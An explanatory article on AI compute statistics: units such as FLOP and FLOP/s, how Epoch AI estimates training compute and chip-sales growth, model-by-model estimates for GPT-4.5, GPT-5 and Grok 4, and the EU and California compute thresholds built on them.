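# AI compute growth statistics and the regulatory thresholds built on them

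## The units behind compute statistics

"Compute" means the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, and also the hardware that performs it. Researchers use statistics on compute growth to forecast what AI will be able to do, and legislators have written compute thresholds into law. Three of the most recent growth rates come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated on November 5, 2026. Training compute, the number of operations used to train one model, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 among frontier language models (here, the top five). New compute, the combined speed of the AI chips sold in a quarter, has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar, the AI chip speed that a dollar buys, has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023.

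People call all of these the growth of AI compute, so "AI compute doubles every nine months" is true of new compute but badly wrong for training compute. A fourth measure, effective compute, is not on the dashboard. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation counts twice as much. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) consider effective compute a better proxy for a model's risks than training compute, but much harder to measure.

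### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as distance does to speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an A100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

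The the spelling "FLOPS" is ambiguous because the last letter can mark a plural or stand for "per second". Chambers defines a flop as an operation, while the Oxford English Dictionary defines it as an operation per second. SecurityWeek reported that the EU's AI Act "measures floating-point operations per second", with a threshold of 10^25, but the Act counts operations, not operations per second.

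That slip completely changes the rule. An H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as the industry's unit of comparison, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were together equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Their combined speed was therefore roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. A threshold of 10^25 operations per second would be 250 times that speed, whereas the same chips running at full speed would perform 10^25 operations in a little over four minutes.

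Neural networks mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which a chip can do in a single instruction. Chip makers usually count that instruction as two FLOP, but some measuring software counts it as one, which halves the total. Some papers also state training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s. It is an amount of compute, despite the "per second" in its name, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* rounds it to 10^20 FLOP.

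### Number formats

Chips can represent a number with 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer. Using fewer bits reduces precision but allows more operations per second. An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and about half that with 16-bit ones, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the FLOP it can do in a day.

Epoch AI treats number formats differently in each of its statistics. For training compute, it counts every operation equally, whatever the format, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. A developer can therefore double a model's recorded training compute on the same chips by switching to a format that has half the bits and runs twice as fast. For chip sales, Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. An A100 counts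 as about 0.32 H100-equivalents, and a B300, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, as about 2.5. For performance per dollar, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, which gives bit-operations per second. A chip that doubles its speed only by halving its bits gains nothing on this measure.

### Stocks and flows

Installed compute is the combined speed of all AI chips in existence on a given date. New compute is the amount added over a given period. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 installed compute tripled, while new compute was 2.7 times that of 2024. Both can be true because the two rates measure different quantities. For example, if installed compute tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents during the year, it started at just under 7 million. About 13 million were therefore added that year, and about 5 million (13 million divided by 2.7) the year before.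 The two growth rates converge only if sales grow at a steady rate for years, which they have not done.

Not every chip in the stock starts running the day it is sold, either. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it takes six.

Training compute is the work that some of the installed chips do for one model over weeks or months. It can grow faster than the installed stock for as long as developers keep increasing the share of the world's chips used for one model or the length of the training run.

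### Training a model and running it

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest training run, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training is any training after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the outputs it wants. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. It also takes FLOP, and a great many when millions of people use a model. These don't count as training compute, but installed compute has to cover both training and inference.

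It is less clear whether post-training compute should count. Heim and Koessler would exclude it. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They also note that many developers may fine-tune the same model repeatedly. But they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Their percentages are a weak guide to current models because they predate the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and which depend on much more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's database has a separate column for fine-tuning compute.

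### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers sometimes publish the training compute of a model. When they do not, an outsider can count the operations that the model must have needed:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model processes a token using each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. For each layer, it computes one set of gradients for the layer's own parameters and another to pass back to the previous layer. Each set takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, the tokens count each time. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters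 for any one token, and only these active parameters count.

The short formula overestimates the compute used to train the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, by more than a third. Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count came to 6.97 × 10^18 FLOP. The model has 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in embedding tables, where the model looks up values without calculating anything. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

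The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips run below their peak because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical utilisation for large training runs.

An invented model can go through both formulas. Say it has 150 billion parameters and its developer trained it once through 12 trillion tokens. Counting operations:

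6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

Say also that the developer used 10,000 H100s for 15 days, which is 1.296 million seconds, with 8-bit numbers and a utilisation of 40%. An H100's exact peak in that format is 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so:

10,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (1.296 × 10^6) = 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP

The close match isn't evidence for either formula, since the inputs were made up to fit. The example is more useful for showing how the estimate varies when an outsider knows the chips and the dates but has to guess the rest. With a utilisation of 30% the hardware estimate falls to 7.7 × 10^24, and with 50% it rises to 1.28 × 10^25. Both utilisation rates are normal, but the resulting estimates fall on opposite sides of the EU's threshold. Someone who assumes 16-bit numbers gets about 5.1 × 10^24. Someone who copies the top speed from Nvidia's data sheet gets 2.05 × 10^25,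 because the sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second, a speed the chip reaches only when it can skip over zeros. Training generally doesn't allow this, as the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark explains in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*.

Epoch AI therefore prefers to count operations whenever it knows enough about the model and its data. For ImageGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020, it estimated compute from the hardware instead. OpenAI had reported about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, and Epoch AI assumed the number format and a utilisation of 30% to reach 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models.

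### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers express the same growth as a yearly factor, a doubling time or a number of orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after T months it has grown by g^(T/12). Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

and the orders of magnitude per year are log10 g. Here g is a factor and not a percentage: growth of 49% a year means g = 1.49, while "5 times a year" is growth of 400%.

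| What grows | Yearly factor | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 17 months |
| New compute, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7 months | 0.52 | 23 months |
| New compute, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 30 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | 21 months | 0.17 | 69 months |

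The two middle rows describe the same quantity over different years. Epoch AI presents the 3.3 figure as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock, but fitted it to quarterly sales. That trend begins in 2022 and includes the 2023 surge, when quarterly additions grew at roughly 6 times a year. The 2.5 trend, which Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on October 29, 2026, begins after that surge.

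Modest differences in the column of yearly factors become large over several years. Over three years, a factor of 5 a year compounds to 125, a factor of 2.5 to about 16, and a factor of 1.49 to 3.3. Uncertainty compounds too: Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 6.0 to 4.6 months and growth of 64 to 216 times over three years.

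Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so growth in the two can be added when it is measured in orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 5-fold in a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold (the 3 is only for illustration), the increases are 0.70 and 0.48 orders of magnitude. They add up to 1.18, a factor of 15, which means effective compute doubles about every three months.

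### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The threshold in California's law on frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to a summary by another law firm, Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Clark calculated in 2024 that, with 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 FLOP takes about 3.5 million hours of H100 time and costs about $7 million, and 10^26 takes ten times as much of both.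 Both laws count the operations used for one model, so the relevant growth rate in the table is that of training compute. At 5 times a year, training compute grows from the European threshold to the Californian one in 17 months. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the European threshold and 5 times the Californian one.

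## Training compute, estimated model by model

The growth rate of 5 times a year for training compute is the slope of a line through separate estimates for individual models. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the first well-known analysis of this kind, used 15 systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used 123. Epoch AI, which continued that work, had compute estimates for 333 notable models by May 2024, and its wider database now lists more than 3,000 systems.

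### Where the numbers come from

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Only one of the totals, 10^25 for Inflection-2, came directly from a developer's announcement. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI calculated 3.8 × 10^25 from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It based other estimates on cost, such as 1.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large, which it worked out from the cost of training and a cloud company's prices. Anthropic had indicated only that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI converted that to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 and entered 3.4 × 10^25.

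When a developer reveals too little about hardware, data or cost, Epoch AI may estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks. Newer models get more out of each operation, so the curves use only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

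Epoch AI tested the method by hiding known compute totals and estimating them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Llama 3 405B was fairly close, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, but the one for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times the true figure. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold.

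Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because their scores also depend on the compute they use at inference. For this or similar reasons, eight of the 33 models have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI listed them because their abilities and the number of chips their developers had made a smaller training run unlikely. For some other undisclosed models, Epoch AI used a range instead of a single number: 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, and 10^24 to 10^26 for the video model Sora Turbo.

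Each record in the database has a confidence grade, which indicates how far the estimate might be from the true value. In 90% of cases, the true value should lie within a factor of 3 of a "confident" estimate, a factor of 10 of a "likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "speculative" one. An estimate still counts as confident if only the utilisation is unknown. MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded only "likely" because its developers reported using one chip for one week but not the number format, which could change the estimate fourfold. GPT-4 is the documentation's example of a speculative record, because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run. Its estimate is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the grade, taken literally, implies a 90% range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

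Errors of this size affect a growth rate less than a single model's figure, because compute grew by a factor of thousands over the trend and independent errors partly cancel. Sevilla and colleagues allowed for them by multiplying each estimate by a random factor between a half and two before refitting the line. That does not correct for errors that drift in one direction. If the estimates were right in 2020 but only a third of the true values by 2026, true growth would be 3^(1/6), or about 1.2, times the measured rate, so 6 times a year instead of 5. Such a drift is plausible because outsiders now have less information than OpenAI had in 2018, when it could confirm most of its figures with the researchers who had built the systems.

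### What belongs to a model's total

Developers often train a model several times to choose settings such as the number of layers, but they rarely report these extra runs. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run, as does Epoch AI, so their estimates leave out much of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments and final runs, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The largest single run known at the time cost about half a billion dollars.

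For the final training run, Epoch AI adds pre-training and post-training compute together when it compares recent models. The main compute column in its database, however, includes pre-training and the training of any earlier model that the developer built on, but excludes any phase that the developer describes as fine-tuning. This exclusion made little difference when post-training used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but it matters for reasoning models.

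The totals leave out the compute that another model used to generate synthetic training data. Counting operations and multiplying chips by hours both cover only the model being trained. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the model that generates it, while training on that token takes 6 per parameter of the model being trained. If a model ten times larger generates all the data, and the smaller model trains on it once, generating the data takes more than three times as much compute as the training. Epoch AI asks whether a smaller model's total should include this compute but does not answer the question.

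For some older systems, the totals do include compute used to generate data. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and most of its recorded training compute went into simulating games. One could defend the difference, since AlphaGo Zero made its own data during training, as a language model does in reinforcement learning. But counting this compute gives AlphaGo Zero and a related system, AlphaGo Master, far higher totals than anything else from 2017, and they have distorted trend lines ever since.

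### The headline rate since 2018

OpenAI chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. Its line runs from AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, to AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero in late 2017. Compute grew 300,000-fold in that time and doubled every 3.4 months, or about 11.5 times a year. (The figure was 3.5 months in the version that AI Impacts quotes.)

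OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. Where it could both count operations and multiply chips by time, the two results often agreed well. For AlexNet, they were 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The estimate for Google's translation system, one of only 15 data points, was rougher. The production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version with published details, but had gone through it once instead of ten times, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied its estimate by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32.

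Lyzhov argued in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Between 2018 and 2021 the compute of the largest run did not double, while a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant about ten doublings. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Writers continued to cite the 3.4-month figure.

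Sevilla and colleagues thought both analyses used too little data and that it was wrong to assume a single trend. They collected "milestone" systems, which had to meet at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance or a notable use. Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months. Across the 98 later systems, it doubled every 5.6 months, growing by a factor of 4.4 each year. Over OpenAI's period alone, their data gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, so the disagreement comes mostly from the choice of years.

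They also found a separate group of large-scale models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only every 9.9 months. These came from large companies with bigger budgets. The researchers first picked them out by eye, then set a cut-off (0.76 standard deviations above other models of the time) that reproduced their choice. They estimated this doubling time from 16 models, and they warn that the apparent slowdown may be noise.

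In its 2024 update, Epoch AI dropped that definition and called a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. On the same data, from 2010 to May 2024, frontier training compute grew by a factor of 3.7 a year under the old definition and 5.3 under the new one. Epoch AI summarized its various results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The current figure of 5 times a year is based on the five largest language models at any given time.

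| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known results | 2012–2017 | 11.5 | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4 | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten | 2010–2024 | 5.3 | 5.0 months |
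| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, without the two AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2 | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5 | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten language models | 2020–2024 | 5.0 | 5.2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | Since 2020 | 5 (4 to 6) | 5.2 months |

### How the choice of models changes the slope

The estimated growth rate depends little on how many models are counted as "top" models. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20 and found that training compute grew by a factor of between 5.15 and 5.44 a year from 2010 to 2024.

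The type of model and the starting year matter much more. Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, nearly twice as fast as at the frontier, because they started far below other kinds of AI and were catching up. The largest ones caught up around mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3, and their compute has since grown by a factor of about 5 a year. A trend line that starts in 2017 combines the catch-up period with the slower growth that followed.

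Growth in training compute across the frontier as a whole also slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers had been running experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters of chips. Including the two AlphaGo systems in the data exaggerates the slowdown, lowering estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2 to 3.3 times a year.

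Outliers distort a series of records even more, since it contains only models that used more compute than every earlier one. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts such a running maximum from Epoch AI's data. One extreme system can keep it flat for years. Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setting models between 2016 and 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months (95% interval 2.3 to 19.3). When they removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, later models no longer had to beat those two, so the number of records rose to nine, and the doubling time fell to 7.5 months.

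Estimating growth from one company's best-known products is even less reliable. For the five main GPT models up to 2024, the estimate is a factor of 10.9 a year, with an interval from 4 to 63, compared with about 5 for all of OpenAI's top models.

Epoch AI also tested its summary rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. The same growth gives 4 to 8 × 10^25 for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out, and the estimate for that model is 5 × 10^25. These matches are weaker evidence for the rate because both models were in the data used to calculate it. With only the data up to June 2020, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Those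 rates give between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 comes from higher spending, according to Epoch AI, with a smaller contribution from better hardware. For models since 2018, Epoch AI divided the growth into three parts:

| Component | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
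|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | About 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | About 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 | About 27% |

The shares are calculated using logarithms because the three factors multiply. Their product is 3.6, less than the 4.2 that Epoch AI found for training compute directly, because many models lack a figure for at least one component. Among the models that have all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may have added a factor of perhaps 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

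Run length is the component most likely to stop growing. Epoch AI looked at 38 top-five language models released after 2020 and found that their training runs had lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. At some point a longer run stops being worthwhile, because a developer that wants a model by a certain date could instead start later and train with better chips and algorithms.

The best length follows from a short calculation. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor G each year, and a run keeps the ones it started with. A run of L years that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to

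L × G^(−L)

which is greatest when L = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35 times, so G is 4.05 and L is 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. Epoch AI puts that rate at between 2 and 6 times a year. The formula gives a best length of 12 months at the low end of this range and less than 6 months at the high end. Growing budgets would also shorten the best run, because developers would gain more by waiting to start, but Epoch AI left this out because it thinks they can add new chips to a run that has already started. It expects run lengths to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

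If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 (5 / 1.4). Compute would then take 22 months to grow tenfold instead of 17. Epoch AI says longer runs account for about a third of the growth, which fits the 1.53 in the table. With the newer figures of 1.4 and 5, the share is about a fifth, so growth might slow less than Epoch AI's estimate implies. Developers could also compensate by using more chips, spread over several sites if necessary. Google spread training over several sites for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

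### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that, on that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. But when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Epoch AI concluded that it had very likely taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, though Epoch did not give a figure for GPT-5.

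The argument depends on how much post-training could achieve. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, OpenAI spends $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new reasoning methods, OpenAI could get the same performance from $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. It could in principle have spent the savings on much more post-training, but that required experiments and specially made data, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, with Anthropic's models ahead at coding. Epoch AI therefore thinks OpenAI post-trained a smaller model as much as it could in the time available.

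This is an inference from outside OpenAI, and even the figure for GPT-4.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts it at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, marked as low-precision. A few months later, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5's training cost to be slightly below Grok 4's, which was about $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per operation, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost only about $63 million, and the $200 million in the illustration would buy about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The comparison with GPT-5 may well still be right, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the two models' training compute differs.

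GPT-5 may not affect a trend line. If five larger models already existed, it never enters the top five, so a line fitted to the top five doesn't change, and neither does a running maximum. Only a line through OpenAI's flagship models would turn down. The best models in general also grew more slowly than the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its compute, which is growth of at most about 1.55 times a year. At the headline rate of 5 times a year, compute would have grown 56-fold. That rate describes the models that used the most compute, which in those years were often not the best.

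Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. Post-training compute had been growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total, and developers could then increase it only by increasing the whole budget. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but outsiders would need reliable details of both training runs to test the prediction.

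### The largest known run

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This too is an estimate. Epoch AI started from what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It arrived at 246 million H100-hours and a cost of $490 million, and it warns that xAI's public statements are often vague.

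Dividing the operations by the chip-hours gives 5.6 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is 57% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which would be unusually high but not impossible, or 29% with 8-bit numbers, which is slightly low. Grok 3 is at 4.6 × 10^26 operations in the mid-2025 list, less than 10% below Grok 4, so it is uncertain even which model used more compute.

If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year since July 2025, it would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. No known run comes close, though larger ones may exist. A forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, includes a guess that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute in pre-training, or 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps a similar amount in reinforcement learning. If the guess is right,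 either model could have used more training compute than Grok 4.

Enough chips exist for a much larger run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Those runs would total about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4. Lee expected the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis to have more than twice that capacity by the end of 2026. Developers can also use such sites for experiments, many smaller models or inference, so their size gives only a rough idea of how large a single run might have been.

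## Total installed compute, estimated from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates installed compute one chip maker at a time. Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI usually divides a company's revenue by an estimated price per chip. The resulting database, *AI Chip Sales*, covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from about the end of 2022, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to about 1.5 times the estimate.

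### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the total, and Nvidia discloses the most. In the fiscal year to January 2025, its data-centre division had revenue of $115.3 billion, of which $102.3 billion came from computing equipment and the rest from networking. Epoch AI leaves out the networking revenue and a further 1–5% for software and cloud services. It splits the remainder between chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each model's revenue by an average price taken from press reports and analysts. For the H100 in 2024 it assumes $25,000 to $32,000, so $10 billion of H100 revenue would represent 310,000 to 400,000 chips.

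Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. For the same chips, Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate is 15% too low, which is too large a gap to be due to rounding. Epoch AI may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so together the two errors understate the total by roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world's compute at the time.

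Estimating the number of Google's chips, called TPUs, takes more guesswork. Google buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom has said that custom processors make up 65–70% of this. After subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, Epoch AI attributes $7–7.5 billion to Google. It then calculates the price per chip from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

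Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon. In January 2026 it estimated, mostly from information about Amazon's large data centres, that the company had deployed about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips. Amazon announced in February that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI corrected its figure. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. Most put 2024 production of the Ascend 910B chip at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

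### From chips to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI then converts the chip counts to H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed. A Trainium2 can do 1,299 trillion operations per second and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so a Trainium2 counts as 0.66 of an H100. Amazon's 1.4 million chips therefore come to about 0.9 million H100-equivalents. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China, counts as 0.15, and Google's TPU v7 counts as 2.3.

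Nvidia's recent growth appears only after this conversion. According to Epoch AI's quarterly table, Nvidia sold about 1.03 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025, slightly fewer than the 1.07 million it sold a year earlier. But measured in H100-equivalents, its sales grew by a factor of 2.9, from 0.83 million to 2.37 million, because most of the chips were now Blackwells.

The H100-equivalent unit measures only a chip's peak speed. Epoch AI counts an H200 as one H100, even though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. The total also excludes the cables and switches that connect chips, which developers need to train large models. It doesn't show how many chips are idle or not yet installed.

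Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals. This probably matters little for now, since chips last several years and sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is less than two years old. If sales stopped growing, retirements would matter much more. Epoch's database also omits smaller chip makers and gaming cards, which some people use for AI.

### Four growth rates from Epoch AI

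Since early 2025, Epoch AI has published several growth rates for the world's AI chips. They differ mainly because they measure different things over different years.

| Published | What was measured | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock of Nvidia chips, at 16-bit speed | Since 2019 | 2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) |
| January 2026 | Quarterly sales of all AI chips, at 8-bit speed | Since 2022 | 3.3 (2.7 to 4.1) |
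| October 2026 | Quarterly sales of all AI chips, at 8-bit speed | 2023 | About 6 |
| October 2026 | Quarterly sales of all AI chips, at 8-bit speed | Since 2024 | 2.5 |

The figure of 2.3 is the only one in the table that describes a stock. Epoch AI based it on a list of known computing clusters, which accounted for about 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and assumed that the other 80% came from the same mix of chips. It also assumed that chips start running three months after sale and last five years on average, and subtracted them from the total as they failed. Changing the average life to three or nine years left the growth rate at 2.3.

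By this method, Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024 had a combined speed of 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, equal to about 3.9 million H100s. The later sales database gives almost the same total. Nvidia's sales from the start of 2022 to September 2024 add up to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, and older chips add roughly 0.4 million. Both estimates rely on Nvidia's revenue, so they aren't fully independent, but they use different methods to work out which chips customers bought.

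Epoch AI's "Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months" estimates that capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 per year. This may be slightly too high, because the data include Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so their addition looks like growth. Epoch AI thinks the effect is minimal because these companies made less than 10% of chips in early 2024, but its own table attributes about 25% of new compute to them in the first quarter of that year. If they had held the same share in 2022 and 2023, the fitted rate would be about 2.9, which is still within Epoch AI's interval.

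The newer rate of 2.5 avoids this problem by starting in 2024, when all five companies are in the data. It also leaves out the 2023 surge that followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July 2026. Meanwhile, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

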